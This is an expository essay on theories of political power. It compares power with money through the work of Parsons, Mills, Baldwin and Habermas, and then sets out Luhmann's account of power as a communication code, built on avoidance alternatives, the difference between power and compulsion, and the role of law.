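Researchers have used the idea of power deflation more than that of credit creation, mainly through the work of the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who adapted it to explain revolutions. *Chalmers Johnson On Revolution*, a summary of his argument, lists power deflation as the first cause and defines it as dependence on more and more force. The other causes are a loss of authority, when people see that force as illegitimate, and "accelerators", events that make armies mutiny or revolutionary leaders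 decide to act. Pillar (1973) used a model from Johnson's book *Revolutionary Change* to look for features common to all the Communist revolutions.

Johnson's version is easier to observe than Parsons's. In the numerical example, enforcement rises from 400 cases a month to 1,000 before any order goes unfulfilled, so an observer could notice the problem early. But a government may also use more force because it has grown stronger or because its opponents have acquired weapons. And to learn how often governments survive deflation, one would have to study cases where no revolution followed as well as revolutions.

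### Who makes the decisions

Parsons first compared power with wealth in his 1957 review of Mills, a critique that Scott treats as the foundation of Parsons's later theory. Parsons admitted that wealth is partly a matter of shares, because what one person owns another can't also own. But people have to produce wealth before they can divide it. In a passage Read quotes, Parsons argued that power likewise "has to be divided or allocated, but it also has to be produced".

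The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* traces a now common distinction to this essay. Distributive power is A's power over B, and collective power is what A and B can do together. The entry associates distributive power with zero-sum situations, but A's power over B can also grow while both become more capable.

Mills was asking about distributive power. *The Power Elite* opens, in a passage Lukes quotes, with ordinary people who seem driven by forces "they can neither understand nor govern". According to Summers in *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite*, the book's central claim is that "insofar as national events are decided, the power elite are those who decide them." That could be true whether the total amount of power rose or fell, and Mills thought the means of power had grown.

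Parsons did answer some of this with evidence. He found it odd that Mills never mentioned Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, as a significant political figure. He also pointed to the reluctance of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, to join Britain and France in military action against Egypt in 1956. Parsons thought this hardly suggested a government ruled by the "military metaphysic" that Mills described. The example counts against the idea that military thinking dominated Washington, but it does little to show that power was widely spread, since Dulles was one of a handful of men who decided what to do about Egypt.

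Parsons argued that the total amount of power can grow, but he never explained how a more powerful polity gives more power to the people in it. He treated wealth, by contrast, as something that individuals and groups could use as well as the whole society. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total output but not the income of a typical household.

The New Deal was a mixed case. Barratt (2014), in *C. Wright Mills and the Theorists of Power*, notes that the Wagner Act of 1935 enabled union membership to grow dramatically, which gave many workers a voice at work. But on Mills's account, parts of business and the political class formed an alliance to administer the New Deal, with union leaders as junior partners. The military joined this alliance during the Second World War and became increasingly dominant in it. If Mills was right, the government became more capable,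 workers gained some power, and the people at the top gained much more.

Parsons's argument means that one can't infer from an elite's gain that everyone else lost an equal amount. It is also a mistake to infer from a group's weakness that somebody is holding it down, which the political theorist Keith Dowding, whom Read cites, calls the "blame fallacy". Mills's remedy didn't depend on the total amount of power being fixed. According to Barratt, Mills hoped in the 1940s that workers would take part in running their workplaces, and that unions would gain experience of organizing production as they took control of it. That would change who makes decisions, and it might also make firms more capable.

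Mark Haugaard, whom Read also discusses, comes closer to connecting the total with individual people. He argues that democratic elections increase the total power in a political system because the losers keep their capacity to act and may win next time, whereas in a violent struggle they might lose that capacity for good. Read adds that this argument holds only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. If the same people lose every time, it is doubtful that the system has expanded power for everyone.

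Mills also doubted that the most important decisions needed public support. *The Structure of Power in American Society* (Mills, 1958), a lecture he gave in England and Germany in 1957, argued that rulers no longer seemed to need justifying ideas as much as they once had. They had made many great decisions, especially international ones, without needing to persuade the public. Parsons thought leaders drew most heavily on political credit in foreign policy, so he and Mills agreed that leaders had unusual freedom there but disagreed about whether voters had lent it to them.

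Parsons and Mills could each cite the Korean War in support of their view. Truman sent troops in June 1950 without asking Congress to declare war. The war became unpopular as it dragged on, and in November 1952 voters elected a Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower, who had promised to go to Korea and seek an end to the fighting. Parsons could say that the voters, like a bank's depositors, had withdrawn what they had put in. Mills could reply that the voters had no say until American soldiers had been fighting for more than two years.

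## How far power resembles money

The hope of finding a political counterpart to money is older than Parsons. The British political scientist George Catlin wrote in 1927 that economics could not have become a science without money, and that a science of politics lacked a similar unit. In the 1960s Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who worked on the idea with Parsons, called power the currency of politics. He thought power made it easier to exchange enforceable decisions for dependable support, as money makes it easier to exchange goods. In *Money and Power*, Baldwin concluded that Parsons and Deutsch should have matched power with something other than money.

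### Money and purchasing power

Someone with a twenty-pound note has money, but he has purchasing power only if somebody will sell him something. Purchasing power is therefore a relation between a buyer and a seller. Money is one resource for bringing that relation about, but it isn't always necessary or sufficient. A baker may give credit to a customer who looks honest, and a rich man adrift in a lifeboat can't buy food.

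Political power in Dahl's sense is also a relation that rests on resources, such as soldiers, votes and legal rights. Baldwin therefore compared it with purchasing power and looked for the counterpart of money among those resources. He thought Parsons and Deutsch had blurred the distinction between power and its resources, much as people do when they call an army "power" and then wonder how a country with a huge army can be powerless. The American sociologist James Coleman at first made a similar objection to Parsons's theory of influence, saying that "influence" names an effect while "money" names a means of getting one. Baldwin notes that Coleman dropped the objection without explaining why.

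Parsons used the word "power" inconsistently, which weakens the possible reply that he had chosen it as his word for the means. He defined power as a capacity to secure the performance of obligations, which sounds like purchasing power, but elsewhere he called it a symbolic medium that people possess and use, which sounds like cash.

Baldwin thought the closest political equivalent of money was the set of symbols by which people recognize a legitimate power-holder, such as badges, titles, uniforms and votes. When a town representative in a western pins a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, people start obeying Wayne. A uniform can also get people to obey someone who has no right to wear it. In October 1906 a shoemaker called Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform, took command of some soldiers he met in Berlin, led them to the town hall in nearby Köpenick, arrested the mayor and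 left with the town's cash.

Voigt's uniform worked like a forged banknote, which buys things until somebody checks it. But a buyer hands over the note, and the seller can then spend it. People don't spend a uniform this way, even though it is the best candidate for political money. Voigt kept his when the soldiers obeyed him, and they received nothing they could use to command anyone else.

Baldwin also found Parsons's and Deutsch's use of "barter" odd. In Deutsch's account, people who support a government in return for one particular decision are bartering, while people who give it general loyalty in return for general leadership are using a currency. Economists instead call an exchange barter if it is direct. A prisoner who accepts cigarettes to smoke them is bartering, but one who accepts them to trade later has begun to use money. By Deutsch's standard, swapping an apple for an orange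 is barter, but swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is a monetary transaction. Parsons himself defined barter in the usual way but then used the word in Deutsch's sense.

Parsons and Deutsch are partly right that power resembles money. A mayor values votes mainly for what they will let him do later, as the second prisoner values cigarettes. But the mayor can't pass the votes on to an engineer he wants to hire. He has to use the authority they give him to create a job, and then offer it to her.

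### A unit of measurement

Money gives people a single scale for comparing very different things. An economy with 500,000 goods and no money would have about 125 billion exchange rates, one for each pair of goods. If people chose one of the goods as a standard, they would need only 499,999 prices.

Politics has no standard measure of value like money. Baldwin considered this a serious problem for the analogy between power and money, because people will accept something to trade later only if they can judge what it will be worth to others. He thought that, without such a measure, likening power to money amounted to comparing politics with an economy that has no money.

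Parsons had already conceded that power differs crucially from money because it can't be measured on a linear scale, though a few pages earlier he had described it as a measure of political value. He attributed the difference to hierarchy, which Baldwin thought explained little. Soldiers, votes and badges are as easy to count as pigs or gold, but people haven't agreed on a common unit for valuing political resources, as they have with money for goods.

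Parsons has the stronger argument about formal offices. The commissioner's ruling prevails over any number of clerks' rulings, so there is no exchange rate for people to agree on. People might agree on a common measure for votes or campaign donations, but agreement couldn't produce one for decisions when some are meant to override others.

However, rank is a poor substitute for a unit of measurement. Skerlep's *Krmilni mediji in posplošene forme komuniciranja* cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's point that power is often informal. A minister's secretary who decides which papers reach the minister's desk may affect more decisions than a deputy minister, but an organization chart wouldn't show this.

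Power has no unit, so nobody can say that a society's power grew by 10 percent. This does limited damage to Parsons's theory, because an observer can still count how many orders people obey and notice when leaders have promised more than they can deliver.

### Saving power and passing it on

A shopkeeper can keep a thousand pounds in the bank for ten years and then leave it to his daughter, who can spend it wherever he could have. Inflation may reduce what the money buys, but who owned it before makes no difference.

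Deutsch thought that power, like money, could be saved, spent or invested. According to Skerlep, Habermas thought that an elected representative's mandate is the closest thing to a deposit, but that stored power tends to decay, partly because using it creates opposition. Terms of office also limit how long power can be stored, since a government elected for five years can't call an election after four and keep the fifth year for later.

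Habermas accepted that one person or institution can transfer power to another, but he did not think it could circulate as freely as money. Power tends to stay tied to particular people and situations. A tax commissioner's successor inherits the position's legal authority, but may need years to earn the respect that made local offices cooperate with the previous commissioner.

Some of these limits come from rules that people could change. French kings sold judgeships, and from 1604 the owners could pay a yearly tax for the right to pass them on to their heirs. In Britain, candidates could buy votes more easily before the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, because they could check how people had voted.

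In *Political Money*, Coleman (1970) observed that modern democracies had copied institutions from ancient Greece and Rome, while economies had moved from barter to bank deposits and credit. He set out to determine which differences between politics and the economy follow from the nature of politics and which are accidental, and to ask what new political institutions might be feasible. Baldwin cites the article as treating the lack of political money as a defect.

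A political currency would need units that count the same whoever holds them and that people can move from one issue to another. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's lower house tried something like this to decide which bills should get funding first. Each member had 100 tokens to spread over about a hundred bills. Votes for a bill used up tokens equal to the square of their number, so a member could cast ten votes for one bill or five votes for each of four. Unlike an ordinary vote, this let members show how much they cared about each bill.

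The tokens had a unit and worked across many issues, so ordinary voting lacks these features partly because of how it is designed. But members could use the tokens only on that list of bills. No member could have used them to overrule the tax commissioner, and a rule that allowed it would have abolished the commissioner's authority.

### How widely a resource works

Baldwin used three terms from Lasswell and Kaplan to describe a resource's reach. Weight is how strongly it affects people's behaviour, scope is which kinds of behaviour it affects, and domain is which people it affects. Money has a very wide scope and domain, so people tend to forget that both have limits. Even a rich person can't easily buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship, and an American quarter doesn't work in a French vending machine.

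Power resources are usually much more limited than money. A police officer can stop a speeding driver but can't order the driver to change jobs. Political scientists call a resource fungible if it works about as well in one field as in another. In 1971 Baldwin used the term "liquidity", and he considered money more liquid than other resources because it buys a greater variety of things, from more people, more quickly.

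Military strength, for example, is less fungible than it looks. In 1975 Iceland, which had no army, extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles. Britain sent frigates to protect its trawlers. Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, and Iceland's government threatened to close a base that NATO used to watch Soviet submarines. Britain accepted the new limits in June 1976. Its nuclear weapons helped deter the Soviet Union, but they were useless in the fishing dispute because nobody believed Britain would use them.

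Parsons said that a complex polity could not run on political barter. Baldwin compared this claim to theories that prove bumblebees can't fly, because complex constitutional states exist even though each official's power in them works only within narrow limits. He suspected that these limits help to protect people from the government. People might therefore not want politics to have its own money, even if it could. In a totalitarian state, for example, membership of the ruling party may get someone obeyed in shops, at parties and in other people's homes, which makes it more like money than a police badge is.

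This is a real problem for the idea of power as one medium for the whole polity, but less of one for Parsons's account of what happens inside an organization. Baldwin himself treats likeness to money as a matter of degree. The tax office can send demands to millions of people but can't tell any of them whom to marry, so its power has a wide domain and a narrow scope, like a voucher that every shop accepts but only for bread.

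### What happens without gold or police

Parsons's comparison between gold and force rested on a view of money that economists had largely abandoned. He explained money's value in two ways, by the metal behind it and by people's confidence in the economy's productivity, and treated both explanations as respectable. Baldwin replied that most economists considered the first one wrong. Gold, like any other good, is valuable because people want it, and its role in the monetary system had changed many times. It had ceased to be legal tender in the United States in 1933. Baldwin therefore asked which of gold's roles in the economy force was supposed to match in politics, and from which period.

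A test came in August 1971, the month Baldwin's article appeared, when President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. The dollar lost much of its value over the next decade, but people went on using it, and no major currency is backed by gold today.

Force seems harder to do without. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police and left the country without a regular police force. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Wartime shortages and armed groups make it hard to say how much of the increase was due to the missing police. Still, most people did not become robbers, so much of their obedience to the law must have rested on something other than the police.

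Parsons could accept the criticism of his monetary history and still hold that leaders fall back on force when confidence fails. That claim doesn't require force to be the ultimate source of all power. But the analogy suggests that force can fade from politics as gold faded from money, and the Danish case gives little support for that.

### Why orders need more justification

In the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas agreed with Parsons that money and power are both media, and he called them "steering media", a term he took from Luhmann. But he thought power needs legitimacy in a way that money does not.

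As Skerlep sets out the argument, power differs from money first in the position of the two parties. A shopkeeper who buys bread and the baker who sells it can each refuse, and each can judge what is good for himself. They don't have to agree on anything beyond the bread and the price. A shopkeeper who receives a tax demand is at a disadvantage from the start, because the tax office can punish him if he refuses. Habermas thought that power could make up for this disadvantage only by serving goals the whole group wants.

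Parsons had said something similar. But power-holders also have a large say in which goals count as the group's. Habermas therefore added that subordinates must be able to examine those goals in public discussion and support or reject them. It isn't enough that a power-holder's demand is legal or fits the society's general values, which Parsons thought supplied legitimacy, because people can always ask again whether the demand is justified.

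The levy for a flood wall that protects only land owned by the governing party's friends would probably count as legitimate under Parsons's definition. Habermas's condition also requires that taxpayers had a fair chance to challenge the claim that the wall served the town. That is a better test but a demanding one, since few taxes have ever had a public debate that everyone affected could join on equal terms.

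Real purchases are not always as balanced as the one in the bakery. Someone who will go hungry without a job can't easily refuse low wages, and the employer doesn't need to make any threat. Habermas was contrasting ideal types, and he held that objecting to the economic system as a whole raises a political question about the legitimacy of the social order. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that money also depends on legitimacy indirectly, through property and contract law.

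Parsons's comparison between legitimacy and confidence in a currency has a weakness. A baker who accepts a banknote only has to predict that others will accept it, and he can do so even if he disapproves of the central bank. If he believes that the tax office has a right to his money, he is making a judgement about what he ought to do, which he cannot settle by predicting what his neighbours will do. People can obey from prediction alone, as Weber knew, but Parsons's definition of power includes the judgement of legitimacy.

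### What can replace agreement

Habermas thought Parsons stretched the analogy with money too far when he extended it to influence and value commitments. Skerlep reports that Habermas found the resemblance vaguer the further Parsons moved from money, until it was only a metaphor.

Money and power change a person's situation, so people can respond to them by working out the consequences. If a town council fines a shopkeeper for leaving snow outside his door, he can pay without agreeing that he deserved it, and the fine can't convince him that he ought to clear the snow. Influence and appeals to values work differently because they depend on convincing the person. If a patient asks why a treatment is necessary, for example, the doctor has to give reasons.

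Habermas called influence and value commitment "generalized forms of communication". They save time and reduce the risk of disagreement because people trust someone's knowledge or moral standing, but they still depend on language and reasons. He also argued that modern societies have no institutions that anchor these forms the way property law anchors money or public office anchors power. The influence a charismatic leader builds up stays attached to that person.

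Habermas's *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society* builds the distinction into a theory of when money and power do harm. They can replace discussion in producing goods and running an administration without necessarily doing damage, provided the law gives them a secure basis. They do damage when they take over passing on culture, holding groups together and bringing up children. Habermas called these parts of life the "lifeworld" and the takeover its "colonization". For example, a school that pays pupils for each book they finish may get them to read more without giving them any reason to care about reading. He presented his placement of this boundary as an assumption to be tested empirically.

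The line between media and reasons is not always sharp. In a constitutional state, a court can ask the tax office to justify a demand, so officials who use power must also be able to give reasons. Baxter (2002), in *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law*, argues that Habermas drew all the distinctions behind his model of power too sharply. If power simply drives the administration and discussion happens elsewhere, it is hard to see how citizens could govern themselves through discussion, which was Habermas's own ideal. Habermas later described a "circulation of power" between the public and the state, which Baxter considers an improvement but impossible to reconcile with the earlier model.

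Habermas's point about influence still holds despite this criticism. A tax office may owe the shopkeeper reasons, but it can collect the tax without persuading him, whereas a doctor who has failed to persuade a patient has no influence left to use.

### What is left of the analogy

A medium doesn't have to share every property of money. Parsons described money as a specialized language, with rules of property and contract in place of grammar. Ordinary language is also a medium, though it can't be banked or priced. So it makes sense to ask which properties of money each part of his theory depends on.

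Parsons's account of power credit requires power to share few of money's properties. It requires only that people usually meet their obligations before anyone enforces them, and that the obligations don't all fall due at once. Both conditions can hold without a unit of power, and even if each office's power works only in its own field. His account of the political equivalent of a bank run doesn't need a unit of power either, because people can lose confidence in a government whose power they can't measure.

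The idea that power circulates needs more revision. A pound stays the same as it passes from a shopkeeper to a baker to a miller, but nothing passes unchanged from the shopkeeper's vote to the tax demand he later receives. At each step, one party's decision gives the next party grounds for making another, so a researcher following power around the circuit would have to trace those grounds.

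## Luhmann's account of power as a communication code

Luhmann tried to explain how one person's decision becomes the grounds for another's. His main statement is *Macht* ("Power"), a short book published in 1975. An English translation appeared in 1979 together with his earlier book on trust, and Christian Morgner and Michael King revised it for Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017). Their introduction explains that critics had complained that systems theorists neglected power. Luhmann had drafted a reply in the late 1960s, which was published only after his death as *Macht im System* (Luhmann, 2013). In it, he conceded that the critics seemed to have a point, but suggested that the usual concept of power might be at fault.

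### The case against the usual concept

Luhmann thought that writers from Hobbes to Dahl had made several assumptions about power, often without stating them. They treated power as a cause of behaviour with predictable effects. They took people's needs as given and thought of power in terms of conflict. They also saw power as a good that someone can possess, within a closed system where the total amount is constant and power-holders form a clear ranking. He thought these assumptions supported each other, so an objection to one weakened them all.

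Luhmann mainly criticized the idea of power as a cause. Every act has countless causes. The shopkeeper pays his tax because the letter came, but also because he had a good December and the bank was open. Anyone who singles out the tax office's power as the decisive cause needs a reason. Luhmann argued that people single out power where they have learned to expect it.

He also objected that a power-holder often can't know what people would have done without the demand, because many of them haven't decided yet. Even afterwards, nobody can tell whether the demand made a difference, and sometimes people would have done the same thing anyway. Luhmann thought a theory of power should cover these cases too.

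This objection is only partly fair to Dahl, because his measure compares probabilities and so allows for people who haven't made up their minds. A tax office can send a reminder to a random half of late payers and compare how many in each half pay, but it can't give up its legal powers over a random half of the country. Dahl's method is therefore better for measuring the effect of particular demands than the standing power behind them.

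If power can exist where it changes nothing, Luhmann needed another way to distinguish a policeman from a man on the street corner who commands drivers to keep right. He distinguished them by what both the person giving the command and the driver know would happen if the driver refused.

### Why a demand needs a medium

A situation is complex, in Luhmann's sense, when it offers more possibilities than anyone can carry out. A clerk with ten letters could answer them in 3,628,800 different orders, but she can use only one. Social systems cope with complexity by making selections, where a selection is one possibility taken out of many, whether or not anyone consciously chose it. The clerk's habit of starting with the oldest letter may come from colleagues who retired before she arrived.

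Suppose a clerk's manager tells her to start with the complaints. She doesn't have to reconsider the other orders in which she could do the work. She takes his selection as given and makes smaller selections of her own, such as how to word each reply. In *Macht*, Luhmann called this a transfer of reduced complexity. As Mile (2021) notes in *How to Conceptualise Power?*, Luhmann later gave up the transfer metaphor because someone who hands a thing over no longer has it, whereas the manager still has his decision after the clerk accepts it.

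Language alone doesn't make people accept each other's selections, since anyone who understands a demand can also say no. In *Moć kao komunikacijski medij*, the Croatian translation of the chapter of *Macht* on codes, Luhmann argued that people therefore need other media as well. Money gets people to part with goods, truth gets them to accept findings they haven't checked, and love gets them to care how events look to someone else. Power gets one person to accept another's action as a premise for their own action. Baraldi (2021), in the glossary entry *Power (Macht)*, explains that this is unlikely to happen by itself because commands are specific and the power-holder can't count on the subordinate sharing their interests.

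Luhmann called power a code because it pairs every demand with an outcome that both sides would rather avoid. His example is a young man who wants to go to university and becomes someone who doesn't want to join the army only when he receives his call-up papers. Weber's definition of power refers to a will that meets resistance, but in Luhmann's example the demand itself creates the opposition between the two wills.

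### How the mechanism works

Luhmann called the unwanted outcome an avoidance alternative (*Vermeidungsalternative*). Guzzini (2001), in *Another sociology for IR?*, and Baraldi describe the mechanism in much the same way. With an employer and an employee, it has four steps:

1. Both see an outcome that could follow a refusal, such as the employee's dismissal.
2. Both want to avoid it. The employee would lose her wages, and the employer would have to train a replacement.
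3. The employee wants to avoid it more than the employer does.
4. The employer makes a demand, and the employee obeys. The dismissal never happens.

In this example, with made-up numbers, the employer wants the employee to work on Saturday, and the lost leisure would leave her worse off by 2. Dismissal would leave her worse off by 10 and the employer worse off by 3. If she is sure that refusing means dismissal, she obeys, because she would rather lose 2 than 10. If she is unsure, her expected loss from refusing is 10 times the chance of dismissal, so she should obey as long as she puts that chance above 20 percent.

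| | Cost of obeying | Cost of dismissal to employee | Cost of dismissal to employer | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2 | 10 | 3 | Obeys if she puts the chance of dismissal above 20% |
| She has another job offer | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refuses even if dismissal is certain |
| She is hard to replace | 2 | 10 | 12 | Obeys above 20%, but has more reason to doubt the threat |

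If another firm offers her a similar job, her loss from dismissal might be only 1. She would then rather be dismissed than work on Saturday. The employer can still dismiss her but has no power to make her work that day. She may also have gained some power herself. If her departure would mean a loss of 1 for her and 3 for the employer, she can threaten to resign unless the employer drops the demand.

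Suppose instead that she still has no other offer but is the only person who understands the payroll software, so the employer would lose 12 by dismissing her. Dismissal would hurt her as much as before, but the employer now has more to lose than she does, and she may guess that the threat is a bluff. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 10 percent, her expected loss from refusing is 1, and she stays at home. The employer's power is now unreliable and depends on what she believes.

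Luhmann recognized that threats have to be credible. Someone who makes a threat communicates that he would rather not carry it out but is prepared to, and the subordinate has to believe both. When people doubt that a power-holder is prepared to act, they are tempted to test him, and a test can quickly reach a point where neither side can back down.

The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the third step. The employee's decision depends on her own costs and on how likely she thinks dismissal is. The employer's cost matters to her only as a clue to that likelihood, and it can mislead her. Even in the original case, dismissing her costs the employer 3 and doesn't get the Saturday work done. The threat is believable mainly because an employer who gives in to her may face fifty more refusals from other employees the following week, and may accept a loss of 12 to prevent them.

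### Freedom and compulsion

In Luhmann's account, power requires that both sides could act otherwise. If an employee couldn't refuse, her employer wouldn't need power over her. The employer must also be free to dismiss her or keep her. If the factory is closing on Friday whatever happens, a manager can't get anyone to work on Saturday by threatening dismissal.

As Zakošek explains in *Teorija moći Niklasa Luhmanna*, an introduction to *Macht*, power is greater when both sides have more possibilities to choose from. A hospital director who gets forty surgeons to follow a common plan has more power than a guard who keeps forty prisoners in their cells, because the surgeons could do many other things and the director's decision still guides what they do.

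Power ends where compulsion begins, because someone who compels another person has to take over that person's decisions. When the shopkeeper pays his tax, he decides for himself how to find the money, perhaps by selling some stock or putting off a holiday. If bailiffs seize his goods, they have to find, value, remove and sell them. A tax office that had to compel everyone would have to make such decisions for every taxpayer. According to Mile, Luhmann held that this burden of decision grows in proportion to the compulsion.

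A power-holder who carries out a threat has therefore failed to get obedience by threatening. Baraldi gives the example of the United Nations ultimatum for Iraq to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Iraq stayed, and an American-led coalition drove its army out. The coalition got what it wanted through force rather than through Iraq's obedience.

However, a sanction that fails in one case may make later threats more effective. In October 1994 Iraq again moved troops towards Kuwait, the United States sent forces to the region, and the Iraqi troops pulled back. Iraq had good reason to take the threat seriously after 1991. Luhmann allowed for this when he wrote that occasional displays of strength can support a power-holder's credibility, at least in fairly simple societies.

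Under Luhmann's distinction between power and compulsion, a robber with a gun exercises power, though of a primitive kind, whereas Parsons held that he does not. The shopkeeper hands over the till because he would rather lose the money than be shot, and the robber would rather not face a murder charge. The robber's power ends if he knocks the shopkeeper down and takes the cash himself. An observer can apply this distinction without asking whether anyone thinks the demand rightful. But Luhmann's concept requires very little freedom. An employee with another job offer and a man at gunpoint both have an alternative, and the concept doesn't distinguish them by how bad that alternative is.

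### Why rewards don't count

If the employer offers the employee a bonus for working on Saturday and she accepts, the employer has used money rather than power. Guzzini reports that Luhmann excluded positive sanctions because including them would make it impossible to tell power from money or love. Luhmann cited Baldwin, who had also stressed the differences between rewards and threats, but disagreed with him about counting both as power.

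A reward can turn into a threat once somebody relies on it. An employee's first Christmas bonus is a pleasant surprise. After ten years she has taken out a mortgage counting on it, and her employer can get her to do things by hinting that it might not come. Dismissal works the same way, since it takes away wages that she first received as payment for her work.

The boundary between money and power therefore depends on what people have come to expect. Two employers could make the same offer of a hundred pounds for a Saturday's work, but one would be offering a worker extra pay while the other would be threatening to withhold a bonus she already expected. This makes the distinction hard for an outsider to apply, but it is still worth drawing because of the asymmetry between promises and threats that Parsons described.

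### Physical force in the background

Physical force is the most extreme avoidance alternative, and Luhmann gave it a special place. Mile gives two of his reasons. The threat of force is relatively reliable, and it works whatever the power-holder wants people to do, so the same police can enforce both tax law and traffic law. Luhmann added that the effectiveness of force depends much less than that of other threats on what a particular person wants. A threat of dismissal is useless against someone who was about to resign, but almost everybody wants to stay out of prison.

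Zakošek describes how Luhmann tied each medium to the human body. Money depends on physical needs, truth on perception, love on sexuality and power on physical force. Communication can't do without bodies, and modern societies manage the connection through organizations, which for power are the police and the army. The decision about when they may use force matters most, and a modern state reserves it for itself.

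In an orderly country most people rarely see force used, though they know it exists. Luhmann explains this through what Morgner and King's introduction to *Trust and Power* calls "temporalizing violence". Force lies in the past, because many states began with a conquest or a civil war, and in the future, as something that will happen to people who break the rules. In the present, officials and citizens can work and live under those rules. Parsons had treated force as a reserve that backs power as gold backs money, but Luhmann's version doesn't depend on a theory of what makes money valuable.

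Zakošek objects that this brings Luhmann back to the theories he wanted to leave behind. If power everywhere presupposes force, it begins to look like domination again. The objection has some merit. An employee who turns up for work after her dismissal will meet a security guard and, if she persists, the police. But she worked on Saturday because she feared losing her wages. The arrangement may need force to exist, even though force explains little about why she obeyed then.

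Violence is not always the most effective threat, as Britain's fishing dispute with Iceland showed. Guzzini raises this point against Luhmann, but his main criticism concerns the small place that Luhmann later gave to power.

### Lawful and unlawful power

Power also divides people into superiors and inferiors. Baraldi points out that this distinction gives inferiors no reason to accept their position and can by itself lead to fighting. In Luhmann's theory, the law adds a second distinction, between lawful and unlawful power. Inferiors can still accept an order as lawful or reject it as unlawful.

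Suppose a large hotel chain refuses to pay a shopkeeper for a delivery of bread. The chain has more money, better lawyers and many other suppliers. But if a court finds that it owes him the money, he can have the bailiffs collect it. He needs no power of his own and doesn't have to ask his neighbours for help. Luhmann compared this to holding a bell-pull for summoning the power-holder. The arrangement works only if officials always use state power when there is a legal ground for it and never without one. Luhmann considered this very improbable, and something no state has fully achieved.

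The two distinctions have to stay separate, because if the powerful were always in the right, nobody could use the law against them. A court must be able to find that the most powerful person in the country acted unlawfully, and to rule in favor of the weakest. Power also remains power when it is unlawful. Scientists can drop a theory once a colleague shows that it is false, but a government that declares a militia unlawful still has to deal with an armed group.

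Law also changes what people gamble on when they disobey. Without it, they gamble that the power-holder isn't prepared to act. Once a fixed rule attaches a fine to speeding, a driver who speeds gambles instead that there is no camera. Luhmann thought this kind of evasion was easier to reconcile with peace, because a driver who slows down for cameras isn't challenging anyone to a trial of strength.

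While writing this chapter in August 1972, Luhmann read in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that politicians of all parties had distanced themselves from a search of a magazine's offices. The public prosecutor had ordered the search, which Luhmann considered lawful, but even the chancellor, Willy Brandt, publicly questioned it. In a footnote, Luhmann asked what Brandt's credibility as a power-holder could rest on if a legal ground was not enough. The alternatives were his good intentions or superior force, and Luhmann thought either would be a step backwards. His criticism is a little harsh, since politicians may criticize a lawful search without stopping it. But if officials came to expect trouble whenever they enforced the law against a newspaper or a party, people would again start to gamble on whether officials were willing to enforce it.

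Parsons thought power depends on legitimacy and linked legitimacy to shared values. Luhmann suggested that law can produce legitimacy without shared values. Law lets people with different kinds of power, such as businessmen, politicians and generals, call on each other's power under conditions that everyone knows in advance, without having to agree about much else. Luhmann's condition is more modest than Parsons's and easier to observe, but neither rules out a lawful levy that benefits only the governing party's friends.

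### Offices and chains of command

Power can outlast the people who exercise it only if it is attached to offices. Luhmann pointed to the Legalists, political advisers in ancient China who worked out an abstract theory of rule free of conventional morality. He thought they fell partly because they did not separate the ruler's office from the ruler. Their influence depended on particular rulers and ended when those rulers were gone.

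Offices can then form chains of power. For Luhmann, a chain exists only if A can direct how B uses power over C, as when a minister tells the tax commissioner what to demand of taxpayers. If a king commands a general, the general instructs his wife, the wife orders the servants about, and the servants bully the neighbours, this is not a chain, because the king can't use the general's household to do anything to the neighbours.

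Chains make more power available than the person at the top could use. A minister can't read a million tax returns, so thousands of officials decide most cases without him. They also acquire power over him, because he depends on what they tell him and how they carry out his orders. Luhmann expected this informal power to be greatest just below the top. The distinction between lawful and unlawful power hardly applies to it, because the law defines what a minister may do but not whom he relies on.

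Letting somebody else decide can also protect subordinates from blame for the result, because people tend to attribute an action to the person who ordered it. An employee may therefore ask for an official instruction. She can also guess what her superior wants and act before he asks, or choose when to bring a problem to his attention. Luhmann counted this last ability as a form of power. If she brings her superior every small decision, or none, he will find it hard to do his job.

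### Rank, past events and contracts instead of measurement

The numbers in the Saturday example made it easy to tell who had power, but in real life nobody knows such numbers. The employer would have to find out how the employee weighs her alternatives and what she expects the employer to do, which depends on what she thinks the employer knows about her.

According to Guzzini, Luhmann thought people use rank, past events (including the prestige gained from them), and contracts as substitutes for measuring power. A colonel doesn't need to find out whether he could win a fight with a captain. A union that won a strike ten years ago may get concessions today without calling another. A tenant and a landlord may not know which of them could hold out longer in a dispute, but the lease specifies who pays for the roof.

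Luhmann wrote that hierarchy saves people from having to measure power or fight to settle unclear cases. Similarly, he argued that party leaders who assume power is zero-sum can quickly see how an election has affected them, since in a parliament of 400 seats, if one party gains ten, the others lose ten. Luhmann agreed with Parsons that a theory of power shouldn't assume a constant total, but he thought the assumption can be part of the code, as a simplification people use when they compete for power. This explains the assumption's popularity better than the idea that political scientists simply made a mistake.

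Rank and the zero-sum assumption suit different occasions. Rank works as long as disputes don't change who outranks whom. During an election or a leadership struggle, rank itself is in dispute, and people start counting votes.

### Would a true measure destroy the substitutes?

Guzzini reports Luhmann's claim that if scientists could ever really measure power, their measure would destroy the substitutes and so change the reality it was meant to describe. Luhmann wasn't worried, because he expected scientists to produce only another substitute, which politicians would ignore.

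The claim is plausible for past events. A union's old victory matters because it is evidence of what the union could do now. If a reliable measure showed that the union had become too weak to strike, employers would stop making concessions based on its reputation. Diplomats care about reputation for a similar reason, since the direct way to find out which of two countries is stronger is to fight a war.

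Rank and contracts are different because they create obligations as well as provide evidence. If a measure showed that a tax commissioner depends heavily on his deputy and would lose any open quarrel with her, she would still have no right to sign his rulings. The landlord would still have to pay for the roof under the lease, even if he turned out to be far stronger than the tenant. Luhmann stressed that legal expectations hold even when people break them, which partly protects them from evidence that someone else has more power.

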